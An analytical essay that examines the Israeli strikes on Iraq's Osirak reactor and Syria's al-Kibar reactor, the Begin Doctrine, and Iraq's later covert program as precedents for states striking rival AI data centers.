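# Osirak, al-Kibar and the Begin Doctrine as precedents for striking AI data centers

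## Preventive strikes and the Begin Doctrine

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. On September 6, 2007, they destroyed another unfinished reactor, which Syria was building in secret at al-Kibar. The policy behind both raids, known as the Begin Doctrine, is that Israel will not allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction. It is named after Menachem Begin, the prime minister who ordered the first raid. *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) finds the same logic in Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025.

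Some strategists now ask whether a state could stop a rival's artificial intelligence program in the same way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and the sabotage it describes includes strikes on data centers. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, urges the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Iranian missiles and drones have already hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. In *Data Center Warfare*,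 the Modern War Institute expects the largest AI sites to become high-value targets.

### Preventive and preemptive strikes

A preemptive strike is made because the attacker believes the enemy is about to attack, while a preventive strike is meant to stop a threat that may arise later. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force by Karl Mueller and colleagues, attributes preemption to a desire to strike first rather than second, and prevention to a desire to fight sooner rather than later, usually because the military balance is shifting toward the enemy. Its standard example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. It calls Osirak a "classic preventive attack" and puts the 2003 invasion of Iraq in the same class. Governments often blur the two terms. In its 2002 security strategy, the Bush administration promised to act "preemptively"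 even where the time and place of an enemy attack remained uncertain, a policy that mostly fits the definition of prevention.

International law treats preemptive and preventive strikes differently. Spector and Cohen, in *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*, trace the traditional rule to the *Caroline* case, an 1837 dispute between the United States and Britain. The rule allows a state to use force before an enemy attacks only if the attack is imminent and nothing short of force would prevent it. A truly preemptive strike can pass this test, but a preventive strike usually fails because no attack is imminent. Begin still called the Osirak raid "anticipatory self-defense at its best," but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Some legal scholars have proposed a looser rule that would let a state strike when it is about to lose its last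 chance to forestall a threat. RAND gave Osirak as the example, but added that no such proposal had won wide acceptance.

Almost no government criticized the 2007 raid on Syria, even after the CIA published its evidence the following spring. Spector and Cohen took this as a sign that states were becoming cautiously more tolerant of preventive force, though they thought calling the silence an endorsement would go too far. *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (2018), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues against drawing any law from the silence. Israel had not claimed self-defense, so the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of states that had consistently denounced such claims, had nothing to rebut and could stay quiet without conceding a legal point. This seems the better view. A government that cited al-Kibar to defend another preventive strike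 could point to other states' silence, but not to any legal claim they had accepted.

Before a preemptive strike, an intelligence agency must work out what the enemy is about to do, and troop movements are at least some evidence. Before a preventive strike, it must predict what the enemy will be able to do, and will want to do, perhaps years ahead. RAND distinguishes doubt about facts that exist but the agency lacks from doubt about a future that is still open, because the enemy has not made up its mind or because events may change it. Better spying helps with the first kind of doubt but does little for the second, which matters more the further off the threat is.

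### Two routes to a bomb, and the start-up deadline

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that fissions readily; nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A state can enrich uranium by raising the share of uranium-235, for example by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. It can also make plutonium by irradiating uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. It must then separate the plutonium chemically from the irradiated uranium, a step called reprocessing. Reprocessing requires its own shielded equipment, so a state needs more than a reactor to make a plutonium bomb.

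How quickly a reactor could give a state a bomb depends heavily on how the state runs it. Eleven days after the raid, Warren Donnelly of the Congressional Research Service estimated how quickly Osirak could have done so, in a paper that appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981). A sophisticated weapon takes about 5 kilograms of plutonium and a simpler one about 15, and a state needs more than that on hand to make one. In ordinary research use, Osirak might have yielded no more than a kilogram a year, which put a first weapon 10 to 30 years away. Run purely to make plutonium, it would more likely have yielded 6 to 10 kilograms a year, and in theory Iraq could have had a weapon within two years. That assumed a finished weapon design, working reprocessing equipment and inspectors who noticed nothing, a combination Donnelly thought unlikely. The reactor's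 fuel was itself highly enriched uranium, and two fresh loads would have been enough for one bomb without any plutonium, though Donnelly did not find it plausible that Iraq could divert that much.

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to try to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors check a plant against its declared design and use seals and cameras to monitor its entrances and exits. The State Department reminded the senators in 1981 that the agency has no power of enforcement, no intelligence service and no authority to search a country for hidden plants. Osirak was a declared site under safeguards, and the worry was that Iraq would place undeclared uranium in and around the core between inspections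 and then remove it. Syria, by contrast, never declared al-Kibar, and inspectors did not visit until after the bombing.

A reactor is also easier to bomb before start-up, the point at which its chain reaction begins. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, but a running reactor fills its fuel with intensely radioactive fission products, which a bomb could scatter. Amos Yadlin's *The Begin Doctrine*, published in 2018 by the Israeli security institute INSS, describes the resulting dilemma. Early on, a strike is feasible but few outsiders regard it as legitimate. By the time they might, the reactor is running and the attacker has lost the option.

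It is debatable how firm that deadline was in 1981. The Israeli government said that bombing Osirak once it was running would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad. In a second paper for the senators, Donnelly calculated that the dose there would not be lethal even with a direct hit, a vaporized core and a wind toward the city. He allowed for some exposure among workers at the site and left the long-term cancer risk open. One weakness in his calculation is that he treated a gram of fission products as equal to a gram of radium, which he admitted was a substantial simplification. Fission products fresh from a running reactor are far more radioactive than radium. His better argument is that conventional bombs are unlikely to release enough heat to vaporize the core and carry the vapor high into the air. If so, the start-up date mattered mainly because Israel's leaders were unwilling, or said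 they were unwilling, to run the risk.

### What Begin declared

Israel acted against its enemies' weapons programs well before it had a doctrine. In 1962 its agents began a campaign against the scientists building rockets for Egypt, and in the mid-1970s the government of Yitzhak Rabin started secret and diplomatic efforts to stop Iraq's nuclear program.

The doctrine dates from the day after the Osirak raid and first appears in the Government of Israel's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981), which its ambassador sent to the Security Council. The government said it had learned from sources "beyond any doubt" that the reactor was meant to produce atomic bombs, that Israel would be their target, and that the reactor would go into operation at the beginning of July or of September. The doctrine's founding sentence, near the end of the letter, says that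 under no circumstances would Israel "allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against our people." The government also said it would defend Israel's citizens "in time," with all the means it had.

The Israeli government offered little that an outsider could check, and one of its claims was soon disputed. Its announcement said Saddam Hussein had stressed that the reactor was meant for use against Israel alone. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, replied in a letter of June 19, now in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, that he did not appear to have made any such statement. The Iraqi text she examined clearly attributed the idea that the reactor endangered Israel to the Israelis. In a message to the American ambassador that December, published by JTA as *Text of Begin's Statement* (1981), Begin still insisted that Israel had had "no doubt" about the reactor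 and declined to say who had supplied the final information.

On June 9, two days after the raid, Begin held a press conference in Tel Aviv and turned the announcement into a lasting commitment. He said Israel had acted "now, not later, because later may be too late." Within four years at most, he said, Saddam would have had three to five bombs, and there would have been another Holocaust. He ended by repeating the pledge. The government's statement the day before had referred to fallout injuring tens of thousands of Baghdad residents, but according to Time's *Attack*, Begin spoke of hundreds of thousands. Asked what Israel would do if Libya got the bomb, he joked that he would deal with one lunatic first and leave Muammar Gaddafi for another time.

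A few days later, Begin said in a CBS television interview, which Spector and Cohen date to June 15, that "this attack will be a precedent for every future government in Israel." He added that every future prime minister would act the same way in similar circumstances.

According to Yadlin's INSS paper, Israel decided in 1981 not to claim the raid, but Begin claimed it anyway, apparently because of the coming election. Yadlin also calls the doctrine "unofficial," and its scope varies between accounts. The 1981 text covers all weapons of mass destruction. Yadlin limits it to nuclear weapons in the hands of hostile states that call for Israel's destruction, and Mark Regev, a former adviser to the prime minister, also mentions only nuclear weapons in The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak*. The 2007 raid fits the narrower reading, since Israel bombed Syria's reactor but not its chemical arsenal.

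Begin declared an aim but did not specify how much evidence a government needs before it strikes, how far a program must have advanced, or what the government should try first. "Develop" could cover anything from buying a reactor to assembling a warhead, and "in time" gives no date. Israeli officials could therefore accept the aim and still oppose the strike. Regev recalls that the heads of Military Intelligence and of the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, both opposed the 1981 raid, and that the opponents expected Iraq to build a new and better-protected reactor. Any state that applied the doctrine to AI would have to settle the same questions of evidence and timing for itself.

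### Data centers, and what to ask of each strike

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialized chips, together with the power supply and cooling they need. CNAS (2025) described amassing such chips as the current path to breakthrough AI capabilities. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on building data centers this year, or about 2 percent of US GDP.

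Developers make a model in a training run, a computation that can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are a file that its holder can copy and run on suitable chips elsewhere. During the run, developers also save copies of the current weights, called checkpoints, so that they can resume from the last one after a breakdown. Bombing a data center destroys chips, but the model survives if copies of its weights are stored elsewhere.

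A past strike can guide a future one only to the extent that the two situations are similar. Five questions cover most of the important similarities and differences.

1. How did the attacker find the program? Iraq bought Osirak openly from France, while Syria, by the CIA's account, had been building al-Kibar secretly since 2001.
2. How sure was the attacker of the program's purpose? A research reactor can serve science or a weapon, and the building may look the same either way.
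3. What set the date? For a reactor, start-up supplies a deadline. For AI, the modeling in *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* suggests that the earliest strikes would do the most damage, at the time when there is least evidence to justify them.
4. What did each side keep secret, before and after? Begin claimed his raid within a day. In 2007 Israel and the United States said nothing officially for seven months, and Yadlin credits Israel's silence with sparing Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, the need to retaliate.
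5. What did the target state do next? It might give up, hit back or rebuild, in the same form or another. Yadlin argues that both programs stalled for far longer than the physical damage would explain, and gives much of the credit to later wars. He also concedes that an attack can sometimes speed up the effort to get a weapon.

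## Osirak, 1981: what Israel knew and why it struck in June

Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, discussed buying the Osirak reactor on a visit to France in September 1975. About two months later the two governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement "for peaceful purposes." The French tried to keep it quiet, but the details leaked within months. By January 1976 the London *Daily Mail* was warning that Iraq might soon be able to make nuclear weapons, as Ford notes in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2005), a study for a US Air Force research institute. For the next five years the Israeli government knew where the reactor was and who was building it, but was unsure whether Iraq meant to use it for a bomb, how fast Iraq could do so, and when the reactor would start up.

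Iraq's choice of equipment gave the first grounds for suspicion. Reiter reports in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that Iraq originally asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and offered a copy of Osiris, a research reactor near Paris in which engineers expose materials to intense neutron radiation. The same neutrons can turn natural uranium into plutonium, though in smaller amounts than the gas-graphite reactor could have made. The fuel was uranium enriched to 93 percent, which can itself be used in a bomb. Italy agreed to supply laboratories, including hot cells, which are shielded rooms where operators handle radioactive material by remote control and can separate plutonium from it.

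Ford calls the hot cells "particularly telling" but goes too far in saying they could have had no other purpose. The French based a similar laboratory for Iraq on one at their own research center in Grenoble. Each item had a civilian use, but the combination looked odd in a country that had barely begun to use the research reactor the Soviet Union had already supplied.

### How Israel followed the project

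Much of what is public about the intelligence effort comes from Israelis who worked on it. One detailed account is Israel Defense's *Operation Opera*, by Rafael Ofek, a former Israeli intelligence analyst. Nahum Admoni, the deputy head of the Mossad, led a joint team called "New Era," made up of Mossad operatives, military intelligence officers and scientists from Israel's atomic energy commission. The team's job was to study the project and stop it.

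The team saw the first sign that the project was going ahead when senior Iraqi scientists traveled to France to discuss it. In mid-1977 the team obtained a plan of Tuwaitha, the nuclear center southeast of Baghdad, and images of earthworks there. The builders had cut the ground away vertically where the plan showed the reactor building, which let the analysts identify it and then work out the rest of the layout.

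Meanwhile the technical section of military intelligence wrote a manual of several dozen pages that charted everything in France and Iraq linked to the project and divided the collection work among the agencies. Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had begun in early 1977 by searching international telegrams for words such as "nuclear" and "atomic." The contractors unintentionally made this easier by buying their own telex machines, because each machine had its own number, which identified a company's messages far better than a keyword could. The unit then moved on to telephone calls, especially between Baghdad and Paris, and the agencies had to gather their French speakers to transcribe them. In early 1980 a message from the site reported that a welding machine had gone missing in the reactor building, and Ofek writes that the analysts could in theory have told the workers which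 room it was in.

Time reported that Israel also had engineering blueprints of the entire reactor. In 1980 the team found out how thick the concrete walls of the spent fuel pool were, and the air force used the drawings to calculate what bombs it would need. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* (2012), CIA director William Casey gave Israel almost unlimited access to American satellite images of the site. Israeli intelligence also detected in real time the landing of the Iraqi transport plane that collected the reactor fuel from France.

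At least one finding may never have reached the planners. An analyst concluded from the times of the telephone calls that the site was almost idle on Fridays and Saturdays, but that some people worked there on Sundays. He passed this on and never learned whether anyone used it. The planners chose a Sunday because they assumed the foreign technicians would have the day off, and the bombs killed a French technician.

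Intercepts of this kind are very good for learning wall thicknesses and delivery dates but much less useful for learning what a buyer intends, because the French engineers on the line had no reason to discuss an Iraqi weapon and probably knew of no plan for one.

### What Saddam said, and the fuel he refused

On September 8, 1975, Saddam publicly called the French deal "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon," but added that this was not the reactor's declared purpose. Reiter takes the remark from a book by the Israeli journalist Shlomo Nakdimon. Reiter also reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in defiance of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That claim rests on the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist. Saddam's son-in-law later called Hamza a "professional liar," and Hamza's former co-author came to think he had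 exaggerated his experiences.

The origin of another remark is less certain. Ford quotes Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, as telling an Iraqi newspaper in 1980 that the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy," not Iran. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes a similar message to Saddam. This may be the statement that Margaret Thatcher looked up after the raid and could not find in the form Israel had given.

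Other Iraqi evidence suggests that no organized weapons program existed yet. Imad Khadduri, another scientist who worked in the program, wrote that the weapons effort began only after the raid. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer also found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a covert program that had not existed before. The two bodies of evidence are compatible if Saddam wanted the option of a bomb but had not yet set up a project to build one. In July 1979, American diplomats had already told the Italians of their "strong belief" that Iraq was after a nuclear capability, according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*.

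At Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings in June 1981, after the raid, Joseph Malone, a Middle East consultant, interpreted the same ambition differently. He compared the program to a "fleet in being," a navy that a country keeps for political weight rather than for fighting. He also wondered why Saddam would put a secret weapons plant where anyone could see it from the road.

In 1977 France announced a new fuel called Caramel, which became something like a test of Iraq's intentions. It was enriched to only about 7 percent, enough to run the reactor but too little for a bomb. That July Israel's ambassador asked the French to send Caramel instead of the 93 percent fuel. They replied that it was untested and not what Iraq had ordered. Iraq rejected Caramel outright, and in 1980 France shipped about 12 kilograms of the 93 percent fuel.

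The refusal is weaker evidence than it may seem. Caramel was not yet commercially available, and a buyer with a signed contract might turn down an unproven substitute for innocent reasons. Israeli experts had already dismissed the offer as a smokescreen. They expected the new fuel to arrive years too late and pointed out that Iraq could still make plutonium in the reactor. Reiter thinks Caramel would have made that harder too.

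### How much plutonium, and how soon

Estimates of the reactor's yearly plutonium output differed by a factor of more than 20. The highest at the time came from Roger Richter, who had left his job as an IAEA inspector three days before he testified to the senators. Reiter collects most of the others. The CIA's two figures come from *The Iraqi Nuclear Program*, an intelligence assessment written in 1983, two years after the raid. Only the higher one includes a "blanket," a layer of natural uranium packed around the core to absorb neutrons.

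At the Israeli rate of 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, the reactor would take seven and a half months to produce the roughly 5 kilograms needed for a first bomb of sophisticated design. A cruder design needs about 15 kilograms, which would take three times as long.

| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 5 kg | Time to 15 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richter | up to 24 kg | 2.5 months | 7.5 months |
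| CIA, with a blanket | 10 kg | 6 months | 18 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months | 22.5 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months | 45 months |
| Iraq, late 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| CIA, without a blanket | 1 kg | 5 years | 15 years |

These times cover only irradiation, not reprocessing, losses in the workshop or the design of the weapon, on which Iraqi scientists still had much work to do ten years later.

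Donnelly, of the Congressional Research Service, estimated that in ordinary research use the reactor would take 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for a first bomb. This is closer to the table's figures than it looks, because he assumed the same yearly output as the CIA's lower estimate but allowed 10 to 30 kilograms for the bomb, to cover waste and a cruder design. He estimated that a reactor run purely to make plutonium would produce 6 to 10 kilograms a year, a range that includes the Israeli estimate.

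The American and Israeli experts largely agreed on the physics and differed mainly on how Iraq would be able to run the reactor. The CIA strongly doubted that Iraq could build a blanket without the French or the IAEA noticing.

Begin publicly claimed three to five bombs within four years. At the Israeli rate, Iraq would have 32 kilograms after four years, enough for six bombs of 5 kilograms each, and enough for three bombs after only two years. Over four years, the French rate yields 16 kilograms, enough for three bombs, while the Iraqi rate yields enough for one and the CIA's lower rate too little for any. Begin's number was therefore a reasonable reading of his own experts' estimate, provided that Iraq could build the sophisticated design, lost little material during production, and hid the operation from the people working in the building. With the cruder design, the Israeli rate yields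 enough for only two bombs in four years.

### Would anyone have noticed?

Reiter reports that to make one bomb's worth of plutonium in secret, the operators would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Each rod would have been about a meter long and weighed up to 20 kilograms. At the Israeli rate of production, that is more than five movements a day for seven and a half months. The operators would also have had to shut the reactor down, rearrange the core and falsify the records.

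French technicians worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports, and the agreement gave them access until 1989. Agency inspectors would have come every two to four weeks. Khadduri called the idea of making plutonium under these conditions "delusional." Hamza claimed in 1998 that the Iraqis had believed they could remove uranium between visits and defeat the cameras, but conceded in 2003 that cheating with that reactor would have been difficult.

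Richter told the senators that the safeguards were far too weak. Inspectors at Osirak had only counted, identified and measured the fresh fuel, which would not detect any other uranium brought in with it. He said they could expect to make three visits a year and had no right to inspect undeclared laboratories such as the Italian hot cells. Iraq was the only treaty member in his region that seriously worried him.

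In a reply that the IAEA checked, American officials conceded that counting fuel would not be enough once the reactor was running. But it had not yet started running, and the agency was still working out the rules for that stage and discussing measures such as cameras. The safeguards agreement already allowed up to 50 person-days of inspection a year at each of the two French reactors, some of it unannounced. The officials also said that keeping the hot cells out of safeguards after nuclear material had arrived would break the treaty. Richter's critics added that he had never been responsible for Iraq.

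Recent events helped his supporters' case. After the Iranian air force attacked Osirak in September 1980, Iraq kept inspectors out for several months, saying the building was unsafe. In January 1981 it imposed a wartime blackout, which would have made any cameras useless. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed on with access to the fuel, and that the IAEA later accounted for all of it. Still, Israel had to judge an incomplete system of controls, with rules and cameras missing, as the start-up date approached.

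The best argument against a secret bomb program at Osirak, with or without inspectors, is that Iraq could not make the reactor's fuel. Donnelly noted that a reactor of this type needs about a third of its fuel replaced every three weeks, so it uses up a full core every nine weeks. At the Israeli rate of production, a bomb would have taken between three and four cores, and France had delivered about one. Heavy fuel use would have been a warning, and France could have stopped the effort by withholding the next shipment. This assumes that the French government would have given up a valuable contract, which the Israelis doubted after years of fruitless protests in Paris.

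The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021) reports that declassified American documents strongly suggest the reactor's European builders had already secretly contained Iraq's nuclear ambitions. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*, which reproduces a summary of the documents, mentions secret French measures to prevent an Iraqi weapons program and says it is unclear whether anyone told the Israelis. If nobody did, Israel was unaware of the most important obstacle to the reactor's misuse, even though it knew details such as the thickness of the reactor's walls.

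### Delay by other means

Efforts to slow the project began about two years before the strike. In April 1979, intruders bombed the reactor core three days before it was due to leave a factory near Toulon. An unknown environmentalist group claimed responsibility, but European authorities blamed the Mossad. Time estimated the delay at two years, while Air & Space Forces Magazine estimated it at six months. Ofek writes that Israel also sent Saddam messages that probably made him hesitate before accepting a repaired core.

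In June 1980 Yahya al-Mashad, an Egyptian scientist with a senior post in the program, was murdered in his Paris hotel room. Abd al-Rahman Rasoul, an Iraqi official connected with the program, died in Paris three months later, apparently of poisoning. In August 1980 three bombs went off at the Italian company supplying the hot cells, and French workers in Iraq received letters threatening to kill them unless they left. The French authorities were not convinced that the Mossad had killed al-Mashad, but they summoned the Israeli ambassador about the letters and made it clear that they suspected Israel of sending them.

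Some of the French workers went home, and construction stopped for several months. If Israel sent the letters, it was driving away the people best placed to notice if Iraq tried to cheat.

Iran bombed Osirak before Israel did. Unredacted's *When Iran Bombed Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (2012) describes how four Iranian Phantom jets crossed the border at dawn on September 30, 1980, eight days into the Iran–Iraq War. They climbed until Iraqi radar could detect them, and then two dropped low and turned toward the reactor at Tuwaitha. They did little damage to it.

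The delays mattered because Israel had no good way to attack the reactor in 1979. Its air force had been studying an attack since 1977, but the Phantoms it then relied on could barely reach the target. Planners also rejected a commando raid, which would have needed more than 200 people deep inside Iraq. Then the Iranian revolution led to the cancellation of Iran's order for American F-16s. Israel took those aircraft early, received the first in July 1980 and had 53 by the time of the raid. Ofek credits the sabotage near Toulon with delaying the reactor until the F-16s arrived.

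### Why June

Defense Minister Ezer Weizman had suspended the air operation before he resigned in May 1980 after disagreements with Begin. Begin took over the ministry, told the air force to resume its preparations, and brought the matter to the cabinet in October. According to Ford, Israel's ambassador in Washington reported around then that Iraq had 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and Begin called an emergency meeting where he urged the ministers to approve in principle destroying the reactor.

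The ambassador's figure of 30 kilograms was probably too high. It may have included fuel that France had promised but not yet sent. France had shipped about 12 kilograms, which by Donnelly's reckoning was too little for a bomb, though 30 would have been enough. The American reply to Richter also said that Iraq held less than a "significant quantity," the IAEA's measure of roughly the amount needed for one bomb.

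Israeli military intelligence forecast in the fall of 1980 that the reactor would start up between July and November 1981. Ofek recalls a bulletin from the agency's technical section that put the date in July, and the Israeli government's announcement after the raid gave early July or early September. Ofek describes the start-up date as the most critical information the leaders wanted, because bombing the reactor after that date might spread harmful fallout in Baghdad and damage Israel politically.

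Donnelly had already argued that conventional bombs were unlikely to send lethal fallout over the city. Richard Wilson, an American physicist who inspected the ruins in December 1982, also rejected the Israeli claim in a 1983 article in *Nature*. If they were right, Israel could have struck after start-up, with some risk to the workers on the site and serious political damage to itself. But a leader who believed in the deadline and took the earliest forecast seriously would have seen June as the last safe month.

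Israel originally planned the raid for May 17. Shimon Peres, the leader of the Labor opposition, learned of the plan and urged Begin to wait because France was changing governments. François Mitterrand, who won the presidency on May 10 and took office on May 21, had told Peres that he would remove the reactor's military potential. Begin postponed the raid. Once in office, Mitterrand decided he had to honor the existing contract, and on May 26 his foreign minister said publicly that France would keep its agreements. Begin then rescheduled the raid for June 7.

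Mitterrand's later conduct gives some support to the case for waiting. By December 1981 his government had decided to supply Iraq with only Caramel fuel in future. Some writers have credited the raid with this decision, but Reiter finds no solid evidence for that and thinks Mitterrand's own views may explain it. If start-up had slipped to November, Israel would have had five more months to see whether France would restrict the fuel without a raid.

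Israel was also due to vote on June 30, and Begin was behind Peres in the polls in May. Ford concludes that domestic political pressure was Begin's main reason for ordering the strike. But Begin also cared about the election because he thought Peres would never attack the reactor. The two motives are hard to separate, since both were reasons to strike in June. However, the cabinet had approved the strike in principle in October 1980, when the next election was not due until November 1981, so the election better explains the date than the decision to attack.

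The heads of the two main intelligence services, Yehoshua Saguy of military intelligence and Yitzhak Hofi of the Mossad, opposed the strike. They had access to everything the New Era team had collected, and at one point, when the immediate danger seemed to have receded, they pressed Begin to call it off. Weizman and Peres also objected. Opponents in the government expected that even a successful raid would only postpone the problem and would turn world opinion against Israel. Amos Yadlin, who flew on the raid and later wrote about it for INSS, lists other arguments against such strikes, including the danger of a wider war and the chance that a gentler solution, such as a change of regime, would emerge with time. Ariel Sharon, Foreign Minister Yitzhak Shamir and the chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, backed Begin.

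So the more important disagreement among the Israelis was about what would happen after the bombing, which they could not predict from French contractors' telexes.

### Washington's surprise

On the afternoon of June 7, eight F-16s took off from the Sinai, each carrying two unguided 2,000-pound bombs. Fourteen of the sixteen bombs hit within 80 seconds. At three the next morning, Israeli intelligence got its first report from inside the ruins from a French engineer's message to his colleagues in France. He had gone in with a flashlight and found smashed concrete slabs under water where the spent fuel pool had been.

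Begin telephoned Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador, that evening and asked him to tell Washington. The Reagan administration had no advance notice and was surprised, though Lewis had expected the raid for almost a year. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* traces his warnings through archival records. In July 1980 Begin called him in and begged the Carter administration to stop further uranium shipments to Iraq. Lewis told Washington to expect some unilateral Israeli action, probably within six months.

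In December he met Begin again and urged restraint. He said that the United States was pressing France and Italy to reconsider their nuclear cooperation with Iraq, and warned that a hasty attack would damage the prospects for peace. Afterward he reported that the Israeli military was pushing Begin hard to act, and advised briefing the incoming administration carefully. He contacted Reagan's transition team himself, but his reports were lost or ignored.

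Two days after the raid, Lewis reminded his superiors that the earlier talks had convinced him Israel would destroy the reactor before it started up. Washington's silence that winter left the administration unprepared, and Begin, who thought Reagan's people were sympathetic to him, probably took it as consent. Timely consultation might not have stopped him, but it could have influenced the date, which was especially bad for American diplomacy. The raid came three days after Begin met Anwar Sadat, who then had to deny complicity.

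### Claiming the raid, and the price

Israeli military intelligence wanted to blame Iran for the strike, which was somewhat plausible because Iran was at war with Iraq and had attacked the same building eight months earlier. But people would probably not have believed the story for long. Iran had no F-16s, and King Hussein of Jordan, a pilot himself, had recognized the Israeli jets as they passed over his yacht in the Gulf of Aqaba. He sent Iraq a warning, but it never reached anyone in authority.

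Begin overruled the advice and announced the raid on Israeli radio the next day. He later explained that Iraq would have named Israel eventually, and that he did not want his country to seem afraid to admit the raid. "What are we, thieves in the night?" he asked. Yadlin suspected that the election also played a part, and the polls make that hard to dismiss. After the 2007 strike on al-Kibar, Israel chose not to acknowledge its role.

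After Israel claimed the raid, the United States suspended delivery of four F-16s while it considered whether Israel had broken the terms on which it bought American weapons. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted a tough response, but declassified papers in the University of Maryland's *The Osirak Air Raid* show that the administration settled on a milder one. On June 12 Reagan approved a plan from Secretary of State Alexander Haig to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment." Three days later National Security Adviser Richard Allen told Reagan that he did not have to decide whether Israel had broken American law, and that the matter should be "treated as a political rather than a legal question."

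The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 487 on June 19. The Council condemned the attack and said Iraq was entitled to redress for the destruction. It also called on Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats in future and to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. It imposed no sanctions, and Israel complied with neither request.

The dispute lasted longer at the IAEA, whose inspectors Israel had publicly called unreliable. At the agency's annual conference in September 1982, members voted to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials, and the American delegation walked out. The United States did not resume full participation until February 1983.

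Begin won Israel's election, and the F-16 deliveries resumed on September 1, 1981. France declined to sell Iraq another reactor. In its 1983 assessment, the CIA called the raid a significant setback for Iraq's program but judged that it had probably not changed the country's long-range nuclear ambitions.

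## Iraq's secret weapons program after the strike, 1981–1991

In September 1981, three months after the raid, Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison. Reiter writes that Jafar was arrested in 1979 on suspicion of collaborating with the opposition. According to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, Jafar had only complained about a colleague's arrest. Saddam asked him why Israel could develop nuclear weapons when Iraq could not, and told him to build a nuclear weapon in secret.

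Jafar, who later ran the program, persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He argued that leaving would look like an admission of guilt, and said, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." IAEA inspectors could then confirm that Israel had destroyed Osirak, and Iraq could pretend that its nuclear projects had ended with the reactor.

Reiter also reports, citing the former UN weapons inspector Scott Ritter, that the Iraqis asked the KGB, the Soviet security service, how to protect industrial sites from another attack. The Soviets taught them to spread facilities out, disguise them, mask their heat, and build walls that would blow away in an explosion but leave the rest of the structure standing, so that workers could rebuild quickly. Iraqi officials later told inspectors they had considered putting reactors and fuel plants underground but found it too expensive,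 according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996). The new plants' main protection was therefore that Israel and the United States did not know about them.

### From plutonium to enrichment

Iraq continued to pursue plutonium after the strike. It tried to get France to rebuild Osirak, and when those talks broke down in 1984 or 1985, Iraqi scientists began designing a replacement under the name Project 182. They planned to salvage heat exchangers, pumps and generators from the ruins of Osirak. The new reactor would have run on natural uranium, so Iraq would not have needed enriched fuel from abroad. The project never got beyond studies, and Iraq let it lapse in mid-1988 because enrichment had priority for resources.

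In *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, Albright (1997) reconstructed the enrichment effort from Iraqi documents, interviews and his work with the inspectors. Iraqi scientists had looked into enrichment in the 1970s, but by Iraq's account its leaders decided to pursue it only after the raid, in late 1981. They set up an Office of Studies and Development under Jafar to do the work.

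Iraqi scientists chose electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) as their main method. An EMIS machine turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a magnet. Uranium-235 atoms are lighter than uranium-238 atoms and curve slightly more sharply, so two collectors can catch the two isotopes separately. American scientists had used such machines to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and the US government had since declassified much of the technology.

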